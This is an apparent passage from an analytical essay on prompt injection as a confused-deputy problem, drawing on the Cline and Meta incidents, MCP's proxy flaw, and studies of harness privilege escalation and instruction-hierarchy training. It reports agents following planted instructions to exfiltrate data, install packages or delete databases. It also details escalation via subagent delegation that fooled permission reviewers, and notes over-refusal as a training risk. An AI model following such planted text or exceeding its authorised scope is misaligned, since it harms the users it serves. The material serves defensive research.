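The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, took up the confused deputy comparison in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argued that security professionals were wrong to compare prompt injection with SQL injection.

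Programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL. A careless website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor who types SQL can add a command of their own, which the database runs. Parameterised queries prevent this. The website sends a command with a gap in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, as the value for the gap. The database then treats the text as a value, whatever it contains.

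Language models do not separate instructions from data, because both share one sequence of tokens. David C lists three kinds of defence: detecting injections, training models to put instructions above data, and marking the data for the model. He thinks all three try to impose a distinction on a technology that does not inherently make it. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, he argues, but a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy", so they can only reduce the risk and limit the damage. He advises developers to assume that an attacker could use any tool the model can call, to restrict the model's actions with ordinary software, and to drop the project if they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

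He also recommends a rule that came out of an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant that had read the supplier's email could then do only what the supplier could do, so it could not send old invoices or check the employee's calendar to suggest a delivery date. According to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*, a proposal David C had highlighted would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents", as its author acknowledged.

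Rajani and colleagues likened SQL injection to a confused deputy that already holds the reference it misuses. This is compatible with the NCSC's contrast, because David C's point is about the cure. He is right that nothing in a model corresponds to a parameterised query. The word "inherently" is harder to assess. Without an enforced boundary, nobody can guarantee that a model will keep instructions and data apart, but a well-trained model might still confuse them only rarely, and David C gives no error rates.

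Quarkslab seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that the confused deputy "isn't an AI issue; it's an authorization issue". The disagreement is largely over which component is the deputy. Quarkslab considers it to be the tool, which accepted an ID number from the model without checking it, and adding a check to the tool did fix the medical assistant. David C considers the model to be the deputy. His view fits the office example better, since the mail tool could correctly verify the employee's identity and still send the invoices.

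### Differences from Hardy's compiler

Hardy's compiler was still doing its own job when a misleading file name caused it to write ordinary debugging output to the wrong place. An assistant that sends out invoices when asked for a summary has taken on somebody else's goal. *Silent Egress* describes the difference as a change in what is ambiguous, from which principal the deputy serves in the traditional cases to what the principal intended in an agent.

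One reply is that Hardy's concept depends on whose authority the deputy uses and for whom, not on the deputy's goals. This reasonably supports calling the agent a confused deputy, but it gives less support for using capabilities as the remedy. Capabilities protected the billing records in Hardy's example because the damage came entirely through a file name. An agent that has adopted a foreign goal can pursue it with any capability it already holds.

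Some attacks on agents follow Hardy's pattern closely. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies cases in which the agent keeps working on the user's task but relies on false data. In one example, the body of an email imitates the formatting of the mail tool's output, so the model reads part of it as a second email from a trusted sender. An ordinary program would treat the imitation as plain text, but models often accepted even inexact copies of the format. Choi and colleagues demonstrated related attacks on browsing and coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and all three companies acknowledged the reports.

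In tests on agents with advanced defences, planted instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, while planted data succeeded up to 50%. Most of the defences aim to stop a model from treating data as instructions, so they offer little protection when the model correctly treats the text as data but is wrong about who wrote it. A customer who passed off BILL as a debugging file exploited the same kind of mistake.

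Another difference is that Hardy's compiler could not judge what anyone intended, so a user could get it to write debugging output to the billing file without persuading it of anything. A model can sometimes judge intent, as it did when it refused the direct request for another patient's record. The rules on delegation depend on this advantage, because no file permission can settle whether "deal with the supplier's email" covers old invoices. But the model has to judge from a context that includes the attacker's text. In the tests that Mellafe Zuvic reports, Mistral Large attempted a forbidden action 3% of the time when the planted request was crude, and 46% of the time when the text presented the same action as part of the user's task.

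The last difference is in how well capabilities fix the problem. Hardy's repaired compiler uses the right capability for each job because its code specifies which one to use. If the office assistant held one capability for writing to colleagues and another for writing to outsiders, the model, rather than fixed code, would choose which to use for the invoices, and the supplier's email could influence that choice.

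Miller raised a related problem when replying to Karp (2025) in *Capabilities and prompt injection*, a thread about a Google DeepMind design that tracks where data came from. Miller wrote that such tracking is probably a good technique if the model is merely fallible. But a fallible programmer might, with some tiny probability, write anything that a malicious one would, so hard guarantees require defences fit for malicious code, which also reject a great deal of correct code. Unlike the model, the harness follows its program. It can reliably withhold a capability from the model, but it cannot ensure that the model uses a capability it has been given for the right purpose.

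### Meta's support assistant

In March 2026 Meta introduced an AI support assistant that could resolve account problems, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Attackers asked it to link their email addresses to other people's Instagram accounts. They then used those addresses to reset the passwords and take over the accounts. On June 1 Krebs on Security (2026) reported that instructions for the attack were circulating on Telegram and that intruders had defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior US Space Force official. In its filing in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), Meta reported that the breach began on April 17, was discovered on May 31, and affected 20,225 people.

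The attackers were the assistant's users, and they asked for a service that it existed to provide. No third party had planted any text, so this was not prompt injection by OpenAI's definition. A perfectly enforced instruction hierarchy would not obviously have helped, because the requests had the correct role, `user`.

Meta's system was nevertheless a confused deputy, and a purer example than the office assistant. It had the right to reset the passwords, which the attackers lacked, and it used that right on accounts they specified. It fits even the narrow definition of Siu and colleagues, if anyone who could open a chat counts as an authenticated user.

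It is less clear how much the language model was to blame. Meta's breach letter, quoted in this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026), stated that the tool "functioned as intended" and that a bug in a separate code path had left the email address unchecked. If so, an ordinary web form connected to the same code would have given the accounts away just as readily. Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* also argues that the system lacked a check on who was asking, and that a more capable model would not have supplied one. But it adds that a human support worker might have grown suspicious of a stranger who wanted to change a celebrity's recovery address. Companies often rely on such discretion without writing it down, and they lose it when they replace the worker with an agent. This plausibly explains how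 such gaps arise, though Meta's letter doesn't confirm that it happened here.

### The Model Context Protocol's proxy flaw

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. The confused deputy described in MCP's *Security Best Practices* is a proxy server between many applications and an outside service, such as a file store. The proxy gives the service's login system the same ID no matter which application it is acting for.

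When a user first approves access, the login system leaves a cookie in the user's browser to record the consent. An attacker can later register a new application with the proxy and send the user a link. If the user clicks it, the login system finds the cookie, treats it as consent, and skips the consent screen. The proxy then sends an authorisation code to the attacker's address, and the attacker exchanges the code for access in the user's name.

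The flaw involves no decision by a model and would be the same if the applications contained no AI. It closely resembles cross-site request forgery, since in both cases a server treats a cookie as evidence of a choice the user did not make. The remedy is also conventional. The proxy must obtain consent for each application separately and send codes only to the exact address that the application registered. This use of Hardy's term is sound, but an MCP server can be free of the "confused deputy problem" in the protocol's sense and still pass a stranger's email to an agent that follows the instructions in it.

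The same guidance forbids a related practice, where an MCP server accepts access tokens issued for other services and passes them on. The service that receives the token may trust a request on the assumption that the server has checked it.

### An agent with no tools

David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides an instruction to approve the CV in its text, and the model follows it. This is prompt injection, but the model can only produce text and has no tools or credentials, so it has no privilege for the candidate to use. The case therefore fails the second condition in *Proof-of-Continuity*.

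Miller's distinction between permission and authority complicates this. The model lacks permission to invite anyone to an interview. But if the recruiter's software automatically invites every candidate above a certain score, the model has the authority to do so, and so does anyone who can control the score. The model and the software together are then a confused deputy. If a recruiter instead reads the scores and decides whom to invite, a candidate who biases the score has misled a person, which is closer to ordinary deception.

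The office assistant could do similar harm even without its sending tool. A line in the supplier's email might lead it to leave the price increase out of the summary, and the employee might approve the order based on that summary. Controls on tool calls do not address this. Mellafe Zuvic notes that the checking program that blocked the redirected payouts does not constrain the text a model returns to its user.

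## How retrieved and tool content ends up in privileged roles

Few developers would deliberately put the supplier's email in a developer message, but ordinary agent software often has the same effect. This is promotion, presenting text to a model under a more privileged role than its source warrants. It happens in three main ways: a developer's template pastes outside text into an instruction, the harness loads stored text under a privileged role, or the harness builds a context for a new task without preserving the record of where the text came from.

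### Text pasted into a template

Developers often write a prompt as a template with gaps, which software fills in before each call to the model. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (Gros and Gleave, 2026) describes this as fairly typical and gives the example of a model that grades answers to maths problems. The grading instructions, the question and the candidate's answer all go into one user message, so anyone who submits an answer writes part of that message.

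The office assistant's developer might similarly have the harness insert the latest email into the developer message each morning to save a tool call. The supplier's line about invoices would then have the developer's authority unless the model inferred that it came from somewhere else.

Pasting is less risky if the template marks the outside text. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer message asks the model to classify a blog comment, enclosed in quotation marks, as spam or not. The comment tells language models that it is definitely not spam, but the model should still classify it as spam because quoted text has no authority. OpenAI warns that without such formatting, it can be "extremely difficult" for the model to tell injected instructions from the developer's own.

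OpenAI gives stricter advice for Agent Builder, its tool for building agents with little or no code. It recommends keeping untrusted variables out of developer messages, according to *Data Exfiltration in OpenAI Agent Builder via MCP* by the security company PromptArmor. PromptArmor complains that such advice leaves the problem to users who may not understand the threat. Microsoft also leaves developers to manage the risk in its Agent Framework. Its documentation lists the components that fetch memories, user profiles and retrieved documents among the trust boundaries developers should consider.

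### The Cline incident

A template of this kind was probably the entry point for a real attack in February 2026. Cline is an open-source coding assistant with about five million installations. On December 21, 2025, its maintainers added a Claude-based agent to sort and answer the issues (problem reports) that people post on the project's GitHub page. Security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan) published an analysis of the agent, *Clinejection*, on February 9.

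Whenever someone opened an issue, the template pasted the issue's title into the agent's prompt beside the maintainers' instructions. Anyone with a GitHub account could therefore write part of the prompt. The agent could run commands, edit files and browse the web. In a copy of the project, Khan used an issue title to make the agent install an outsider's package, and every attempt worked. The agent did not have Cline's publishing credentials, but it shared a cache with a nightly release job that did, so an attacker who controlled the agent could go on to steal them.

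Khan had reported the flaw on January 1 and received no answer. Cline removed the agent on the day of publication and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token and left an exposed one active. On February 17, someone used a stolen token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) records that the package included an added script that installed another agent, OpenClaw, on the user's computer. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later.

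Khan found signs of tampering in the nightly release job from as early as January 31, but could not confirm that the intruder had entered through the issue agent. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a later investigation, concluded that the intruder found Khan's test before Khan published it and used the same flaw to steal the credentials.

The template automatically made the issue title part of the prompt, without any decision by a model. Moving the title elsewhere would not have made the agent safe, because it had to read the issues to sort them, and an instruction could still have reached it as tool output. Khan instead recommends limiting authority to act by removing the agent's ability to run commands and edit files, stopping release jobs from using the shared cache, and giving nightly releases their own credentials.

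### Stored instructions and descriptions

Agents also receive text that nobody wrote for the current conversation. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examines where 12 harnesses, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, get the text they give to models. The sources include memory files, which hold preferences and rules for later sessions, and skills, which are short instruction files for particular jobs. Harnesses also load tool descriptions, and some add directory names or programmers' notes on recent code changes.

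Harnesses differ in how much privilege they give this text. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Context Gets Root* that Codex presents a project's AGENTS.md file, which contains instructions for coding agents, at the level of a user message. Kimi and OpenCode, two other coding harnesses, load AGENTS.md at system level. Harnesses typically load an installed skill's name and description at system level and present the rest at user level once the agent uses the skill.

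Outsiders often write this material. If a harness copies a third-party tool's description into a system or developer message, the tool's publisher has written part of that message. Li and colleagues add that public collections of skills and tools often lack strong security checks.

An agent can also move text into a more privileged role by saving it. Suppose the office assistant records in its memory file that old invoices should go to the supplier's new address, and the harness loads that file into the system prompt the next day. The supplier's request then appears as a standing instruction, and the email it came from may no longer be in the context.

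Li and colleagues treat this kind of persistence as a separate form of escalation. They assign each source a scope, which may be a single session, a project or everything the user does with the agent. An instruction in a tool's output normally disappears when the session ends, but one saved to a memory file could affect every later project. Moving an instruction to a wider scope therefore counts as escalation even if its role stays the same.

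Li and colleagues built an analysis program that uses a language model to help trace sources in a harness's code, then runs the harness to check the results. Across the 12 harnesses, they reported 282 sources that attackers could exploit through one form of escalation or the other. The count doesn't measure how often anyone has attacked these sources. After Li and colleagues reported the problems, some vendors, including those of Codex and Gemini CLI, released new versions to reduce the risk.

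### Contexts rebuilt for a new task

An agent with a large job can hand part of it to a subagent, which is another model instance with a fresh context. The main agent writes the task, and the harness presents it to the subagent as a user message. If the main agent copied the task from a web page, the subagent receives the page's text as if a user had typed it.

Stored goals and scheduled tasks can also move retrieved content into the user role within a single agent. The harness keeps sending the agent a stored goal until the agent finishes or gives up, and it sends a scheduled task's saved prompt at a set time. In both cases, the model may have written the text after reading someone else's document, and the harness later returns it as a user message. The delay also makes the original source harder to trace.

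PromptArmor demonstrated a related loss of information in a sales workflow with three agents. The first read web form submissions, the second fetched customer records, and the third sent emails. In its written reasoning, the first agent identified an instruction in a submission as an attack and decided not to follow it. It still passed the submission on, because forwarding submissions was its task. The third agent then followed the instruction and emailed customer records to the attacker.

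### Origin level and assigned level

He and colleagues define this kind of change formally. They sort the roles of different providers into three levels:

tool < user < system-effective

The top level covers system prompts, developer messages and anything else that the harness places above ordinary user messages. Each piece of content *c* has an origin level, P(c), which is the level at which it first enters the agent and which never changes. It also has an assigned level, P_har(c, t), which the harness sets each time it constructs a context, with *t* marking the step. Instruction privilege escalation occurs if, at some step,

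P_har(c, t) > P(c)

The model receives the content and its assigned level, but not its origin level. The table applies the definition to the supplier's line about invoices.

| What happens to the line | Origin level | Assigned level | Escalation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reading tool returns the email, and the assistant summarises it | tool | tool | No |
| The assistant gives the line to a subagent as a task | tool | user | Yes |
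| The assistant saves the line in a memory file, which the harness loads into the system prompt the next day | tool | system-effective | Yes |
| A template pastes the email into a developer message before the assistant has read it | system-effective | system-effective | No |

The last row shows a gap in the definition. Pasting the email into a developer message gives the supplier a developer's instruction privilege, which is promotion in the ordinary sense. But the email first enters the agent at that level, so its assigned level never exceeds its origin level. The same is true of the issue title in Cline's prompt. The definition covers only changes of level inside the agent, not a first label that was wrong. Covering templates as well would require comparing the assigned level with the trust that the source deserves, which the harness may not know.

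A main agent may also describe a task to its subagent in its own words, which makes the attacker's content harder to trace from one context to the next. Li and colleagues allow for this by requiring only that the content in the more privileged source be similar to the attacker's.

### Attacks on six coding harnesses

He and colleagues tested escalation on six harnesses: Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Kimi and OpenCode. The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the results do not cover models released since August 2026. In each trial, an agent set up and started a simple to-do application from a repository that contained an attacker's files. The attacker had 13 objectives, such as stealing a secret key, deleting a database or gaining remote control of the computer. The harmful code was ordinary, readable Python, so a model that inspected it had a fair chance of recognising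 what the code did.

For comparison, He and colleagues first tried three existing attack methods that left the text at tool level, allowing ten attempts for each. One of the methods relied on forged role markers. The most successful method achieved seven of the 13 objectives on Gemini CLI, one each on Qwen Code and OpenCode, and none on the other three harnesses.

In the main experiment, text in the repository led the main agent to delegate the harmful task to a subagent, and the harness presented the task to the subagent as a user message. This attack achieved all 13 objectives on all six harnesses, again with at most ten attempts at each. The change of role also misled automated permission reviewers, which are models that check an agent's proposed actions. Once the task had reached a subagent as a user message, the attack succeeded 97.3% of the time on average.

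That average leaves out attempts in which the main agent never delegated the task. Across all attempts, the success rate ranged from 31.7% on Claude Code to 100% on Codex. In the tests without a permission reviewer, Claude Code's main agent didn't delegate the task in about two-thirds of attempts, but every task it delegated led to a successful attack.

It is unclear how much of the increase the role label caused, because delegation also removed the surrounding evidence. The main agent had read the attacker's files, while the subagent received only a short task. In one trial with Codex, the main agent inspected a server program, recognised that it would let outsiders run commands, and refused to start it. When the same job was delegated to the subagent, it started the program directly. Some of the difference may have arisen because the subagent didn't know where the task came from, which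 would have mattered under any role.

He and colleagues also tested attacks that place text in a system prompt. The attacker used a promoted task to install a custom subagent, and the harness then loaded the subagent's configuration as a system prompt. In one version, that prompt openly described a harmful change to the application. Without a permission reviewer, this version achieved none of the 13 objectives on Claude Code, 7 each on Codex and Kimi, 8 on Gemini CLI, 11 on Qwen Code and all 13 on OpenCode. Claude Code's subagent treated the change as unrelated to the user's request and refused to make it.

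Claude Code's result shows that a model can resist harmful text even when it arrives at a high level. But in a second version, where the harmful code was in a separate script, the attack achieved all 13 objectives on every harness, including Claude Code. The resistance seems to have depended on the harm being visible in the prompt. A request to send a supplier its old invoices would be harder to catch this way, because nothing in it looks harmful.

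Other ways of rebuilding the context gave similar results. He et al. tested a stored goal in Codex and scheduled tasks in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, and achieved all 13 objectives in each case.

### The harness as the deputy

A model that follows the supplier's request because it arrived in a user message may be obeying the instruction hierarchy perfectly while acting for someone other than the user. Training it to follow the hierarchy more strictly would not help, and might make it more likely to follow text placed in a more privileged role than its source warrants.

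In this situation, the harness is the confused deputy. It has the authority to label messages so that it can pass on the employee's requests as the employee's. The supplier can only send an email, but when the harness puts the supplier's line in a user message, it uses that authority on the supplier's behalf. In Miller's terms, the supplier has no permission to write a user message but has the authority to get one written.

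A harness that puts retrieved or tool content in a privileged role resembles Hardy's compiler, but it is closer to Rajani and colleagues' deputy, which copies an attacker's value into a protected location. Hardy's user chose the file that the compiler overwrote, whereas the supplier of retrieved or tool content provides text and the harness determines where it goes. Provenance tracking stopped the attack on Rajani and colleagues' deputy where capabilities could not, which suggests that harnesses need to record each text's source and check it before they assign a role.

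The argument works best for templates and automatically loaded files, where fixed code assigns the role and the model has no influence over it. With subagents, the model is partly responsible. He and colleagues maintain that their attacks do not rely on prompt injection and that every component may behave exactly as configured and trained. But the main agent first had to act on text from the attacker's repository by delegating the task. If neither the user nor the developer had asked for the delegation, it was prompt injection in the usual sense, even though delegating a task looks more innocent than carrying it out.

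It is less clear whether the main agent made a mistake. Under OpenAI's rules on implicit delegation, a request to set up an application would usually cover the setup steps in the project's README. A main agent that passes those steps to a subagent may reasonably treat them as what the user wanted. It still has the README in its context and can reconsider if a step looks suspicious. The subagent cannot, because the harness presents the main agent's questionable inference about the user's wishes as an ordinary user message.

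### Legitimate promotion

One objection is that agents need some promotion to work. If the employee asks the assistant to sort a year of supplier emails, it may divide the job among several subagents, each of which has to treat its share as a request. If the harness presented the tasks as tool output, the subagents would have no instruction to follow. Anthropic's rules avoid this by having subagents treat the Claude instance directing them as an operator or user.

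Under He and colleagues' definition, there is no escalation when the harness copies the employee's own words into a subagent's user message, because the origin and assigned levels are both "user". The definition is less helpful when the main agent writes the task itself, because He and colleagues assign no level to a model's output. OpenAI gives such output no authority, so under its ranking almost every task that one agent writes for another gains privilege when it is delivered.

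The definition also covers changes that the user wants. The employee might ask the assistant to follow the monthly steps in the company's finance handbook, and the assistant might schedule one of them for Friday. The step first entered as tool output and returns on Friday as a user message, so it meets the definition of escalation even though the employee asked for this and nobody misused anything. He and colleagues allow for such cases, since their definition requires neither an action nor harm.

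The objection is therefore a good reason to reject a rule that text may never move to a higher level, but it is a weaker defense of the harnesses that He and colleagues tested. The Friday task is legitimate because the employee's request covered the handbook, but the user message that the harness creates on Friday does not record this. If the assistant had scheduled the supplier's request instead, the message would have had the same role and format. The model needs a record of who asked for the task and which document it came from, and the harness has discarded both.

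Under OpenAI's Model Spec, an agent must ensure that its subagents keep to the scope of autonomy agreed with the user, which covers the goals they may pursue, the side effects they may cause and when they must stop to ask. A scope limited to summarising emails would rule out sending invoices, even if the request to send them arrived as a user message. The scope limit would offer less protection if the user had authorised the assistant to deal with suppliers' requests, since that might include sending invoices.

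### Moving untrusted text to a lower role

If a high role gives untrusted text too much influence, moving the text to a lower role should reduce that influence. Gros and Gleave tested this with mock tool calls, in which the developer adds a fake tool request and a fake result containing the text before the model runs. The model then receives the text under the role with the least authority.

Gros and Gleave used three grading tasks: marking a maths answer correct or incorrect, scoring a response from 1 to 10, and choosing the better of two responses. The attacker wanted a good result for a response that didn't deserve one. For each of seven models and each prompt arrangement, they ran 18 automated searches for an effective attack. Each search had seven rounds, and they then tested its best attack on 60 new items. They put about the same effort into every search so that no arrangement would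 look safer merely because it had been attacked less.

Gros and Gleave expected the mock tool calls to help. In 60 comparisons with ordinary prompts, attacks succeeded more often with mock tool calls in 29 and less often in one, while 30 were inconclusive. The maths task gave the clearest results, with attacks succeeding more often in 17 of 21 comparisons. The table gives the average share of wrong answers that the attacks got each model to mark correct. In every arrangement, the grading instructions were in a system message. The warnings told the model that the answer was untrusted.

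| Model | Answer in user message | Answer in mock tool result | User message, with warning | Mock tool result, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 60% | 2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75% | 97% | 65% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66% | 91% | 36% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 91% | 52% | 85% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 26% | 53% | 34% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 52% | 80% | 36% | 68% |
| Qwen3 8B | 91% | 100% | 81% | 99% |

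A warning almost eliminated the attacks on GPT-5.4 when the answer was in a user message, but made no useful difference when the answer was in a mock tool result. Mock tool calls did clearly better in only one comparison in the study, which was for Gemma on this task with a warning in both arrangements. On the other two tasks, the effect was smaller and varied between models.

Gros and Gleave suggest that the attacks may succeed because models learn during training that tools are usually right, since a search result or a program's output is often more accurate than what the user or the model believes. A model could then accept a tool's output as evidence even if it gives that output no authority as an instruction. Many of the successful attacks falsely claimed that the answer had already been checked, and a grader that believes this claim will mark the answer correct without disobeying anyone.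 Choi and colleagues' attacks on agents exploit a similar kind of trust, and planted data worked far more often in them than planted instructions.

Gros and Gleave conclude that roles are overloaded because a single label has to convey both where a text came from and how far to trust it. The office assistant, for example, has to trust parts of the same tool result to different degrees. It should accept the mail tool's record of who sent an email and when, treat the supplier's figures as the supplier's claims, and follow none of the instructions in the email.

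The experiment is limited evidence about agents because the models graded text and took no actions, and each attack had to work unchanged on many questions. Most of the models also ran without extended reasoning. When Gros and Gleave replayed the maths attacks on GPT-5.4 mini with medium reasoning, the success rate with mock tool calls fell from 97% to 27%, although they did not search for new attacks suited to that setting. An earlier, smaller test of the same idea on GPT-4o mini had a success rate of only 1%, but it used a simple, unoptimised attack. Gros and Gleave think mock calls might work better if they imitated the tools and sequence of steps in a real harness, which they did not test.

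## What instruction-hierarchy training teaches, and what it assumes

A role label affects a model only if training has taught it to treat roles differently. OpenAI researchers published the first method for this in 2024, and later training has made models much better at resolving conflicts between roles. But most of this work concerns which of two conflicting instructions a model should follow, and the supplier's line about invoices doesn't conflict with anything the employee or the developer wrote.

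### Aligned and misaligned instructions

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, compared the models of the time to an operating system that runs every program in kernel mode, with unrestricted access to the machine. Instructions on a stranger's web page could influence a model as strongly as the developer's instructions. To address this, they ranked system messages, which then came from the developer, above user messages, and user messages above tool output, and trained a model to follow that ranking.

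"The Instruction Hierarchy" sorts lower-ranked instructions into two kinds. An aligned instruction shares the goals and rules of the instructions above it, and the model should follow it, as when a customer asks a car-selling bot to speak Spanish. A misaligned instruction opposes the instructions above it or is unrelated to them. If a customer asks the car bot to explain an equation from fluid dynamics, it should decline, even though nobody told it to avoid physics.

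For aligned instructions, the researchers split compound requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces and spread them over different roles. They then trained the model to reply as if the whole request had been in the system message. For misaligned instructions, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the instruction, or to refuse if it could not proceed.

Wallace and colleagues assumed for training that every instruction in a web page or tool result was misaligned, though they acknowledged that a web page can contain an aligned one, such as a prompt to click for a basketball score. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, to train one model to write misleading instructions into search results. They then trained another model to answer as if those instructions were absent.

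The method improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's resistance to system message extraction by 63%. It also improved resistance to attacks that the researchers had left out of training, including instructions in the output of tools other than the browser. Explaining the ranking in a system message worked much less well than training. On two tests of harmless requests that resembled attacks, the model refused more often after training. Wallace and colleagues expected that powerful attacks would still succeed.

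A model that fully learned this lesson would leave the invoices alone, no matter what the employee asked. It would also ignore the setup steps in a project's README, which is why OpenAI's later rules on delegation are more permissive.

### Separate channels for instructions and data

Another line of research replaced the ranking with two channels, one for instructions and one for data. *StruQ* (2024) describes a front end, ordinary software that puts the developer's prompt and the outside data into separate parts of a structured query. The front end marks the boundary with special delimiters and removes special tokens from the data so that the data cannot contain those delimiters. Training teaches the model to answer the prompt and ignore any instructions in the data.

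*SecAlign* (2024) keeps this format but changes the training. Each example contains an injected instruction and two replies, one to each instruction, and training adjusts the model to prefer the reply to the real one. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model, this cut the success rate of the strongest attack tested to 8%. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) reported that attacks designed around a model's architecture could break defences of this type.

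Structured queries resemble the parameterised queries that protect databases in that software enforces the boundary between instructions and data in the format. However, the model learns to ignore instructions on the data side through training, which can fail. The design also doesn't allow delegation, so an employee who wants the assistant to carry out the steps in a handbook would have to promote them to the instruction channel.

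### IH-Challenge

OpenAI returned to the problem in March 2026 with a set of training tasks, which Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) describe in *IH-Challenge*. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists three ways such training can go wrong. A model may fail a task because it is hard, not because the model chose the wrong instruction. A model used to grade the replies may misjudge subtle conflicts between instructions. And the trained model may learn to refuse anything suspicious, which earns a high reward but makes it less useful.

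Each task in IH-Challenge has a message from a higher-ranked role with a simple rule, such as including the word "kiwi" or never revealing a PIN. It also has an empty slot for a lower-ranked message and a short Python program that checks whether a reply keeps the rule. The program stays valid whatever goes into the slot, because only the higher-ranked message determines a correct reply. Training on a task goes as follows:

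1. An attacker model without safety guardrails reads the rule and writes a message meant to get the trained model to break it.
2. A testing tool puts the message into the slot, runs the current version of the trained model and reports whether the reply kept the rule.
3. The attacker uses the report to revise its message, until it stops or runs out of attempts.
4. The trained model replies several times to the final message, the Python program scores the replies, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

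The attacker never learns from one task to the next, but its messages still get harder, because it tests them on a model that keeps improving.

To discourage blanket refusal, Guo and colleagues included tasks in which a harmless request looks forbidden. In one, the higher-ranked message includes a password and a note that it is not confidential, and the model fails if it refuses to reveal the password. When they left these tasks out, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%. But the trained model's score for accepting harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and its helpfulness on safety tests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

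The researchers applied the method to GPT-5-Mini. Robustness in the table is the share of cases in which the model kept the higher-ranked rule.

| Measure | GPT-5-Mini | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Robustness against people who kept revising their attacks | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Unsafe behaviour on safety tests | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Robustness on OpenAI's internal prompt injection test | 44% | 100% |
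| Robustness in conflicts between system and developer | 86% | 86% |
| Chats in which graders preferred it to OpenAI's older o1 model | 71% | 66% |
| Score for matching users' preferences | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The trained model was safer when its system message included a safety policy, and it was no less helpful. Its scores on science and maths tests hardly changed, but its chat quality fell modestly. The gains did not extend to conflicts between system and developer messages.

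Of these results, the human testing is the best evidence of how the model handles a determined attacker. The 127 paid testers competed for bounties, usually $510 for each combination of model and task type, and made an average of 52 attempts per task against the trained model. They succeeded on 11.7% of the tasks, compared with 36.2% for the original model. Having the trained model also review its own replies for violations lowered this to 7.1%. Guo and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against a fixed copy of the improved model, and the attacker's success rate kept climbing. The 100% on the internal injection test, by contrast, came from a fixed collection of attacks.

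### The rule in symbols

Guo and colleagues state the hierarchy as a procedure that narrows a set of acceptable replies. B₀ contains every possible reply. The roles take turns in descending order: system, developer, user, tool. Cᵢ is the set of replies that satisfy the instructions of role *i*, and Bᵢ is what remains after that role's turn:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one reply is in both sets

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

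Each role's instructions rule out the replies that do not satisfy them. If no replies would remain, the instructions have no effect. The accompanying text makes clear that only the conflicting instructions should be dropped, although the rule, read literally, would let one impossible instruction cancel all the others from the same role.

The next table applies the procedure to the office assistant. A "reply" here is everything the assistant does before it ends its turn, including tool calls.

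| Role | Instruction | Acceptable replies after this role's turn |
|---|---|---|
| System | Follow OpenAI's safety rules | B₁: replies that keep the safety rules |
| Developer | Help the employee, using the mail tools | B₂: replies in B₁ that do this job |
| User | Summarise the supplier's latest email | B₃: replies in B₂ that contain the summary |
| Tool | Send past invoices to an outside address | B₄: replies in B₃ that also send the invoices |

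An assistant can summarise an email and send invoices in the same turn, so some replies remain after the last step, and the supplier's instruction takes effect. The procedure requires this outcome, because every reply in B₄ sends the invoices. An assistant that only wrote the summary would break the rule.

If the developer had forbidden mail to outside addresses, no reply in B₃ could satisfy the supplier, and the procedure would discard the request. The same would happen if the employee had asked only for a summary. But this protection works only if somebody anticipated the request. Hardy rejected a ban on the file name BILL for the same reason.

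### Priority and authority

The office case depends on the difference between priority and authority, which a ranking hides. Priority determines which of two conflicting instructions wins, while authority determines whether a text may instruct the model at all. A role at the bottom of a ranking loses every conflict, but it still has authority over anything that higher-ranked instructions don't cover.

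OpenAI's Model Spec closes this gap in its written rules by giving tool output no authority by default. In the symbols above, the supplier's email produces no set C₄, so the procedure ends with B₃. If the employee delegates by asking the assistant to deal with the email, the email does produce C₄, limited to what the delegation covers.

OpenAI's public statements don't always separate the two ideas. In its March 2026 summary, OpenAI puts tool output last in a single ranking and tells models to follow lower-priority instructions only when they don't conflict with higher-priority ones. It also says models should ignore malicious instructions in tool output. A supplier's honest request for copies of old invoices is neither malicious nor in conflict with higher-priority instructions, so neither rule stops a model from following it.

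Other researchers close the gap by broadening what counts as a conflict. Wallace and colleagues did so when they classed unrelated instructions as misaligned. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), Kariyappa and Suh define conflict to include actions outside the scope that higher-ranked parties have authorised. In their example, a system message forbids sharing project details outside a company, and an outsider emails to ask when the next model will be released. The question is only data if the user wants a summary of new emails, but if the user wants the emails answered, it implies an instruction that conflicts with the system message.

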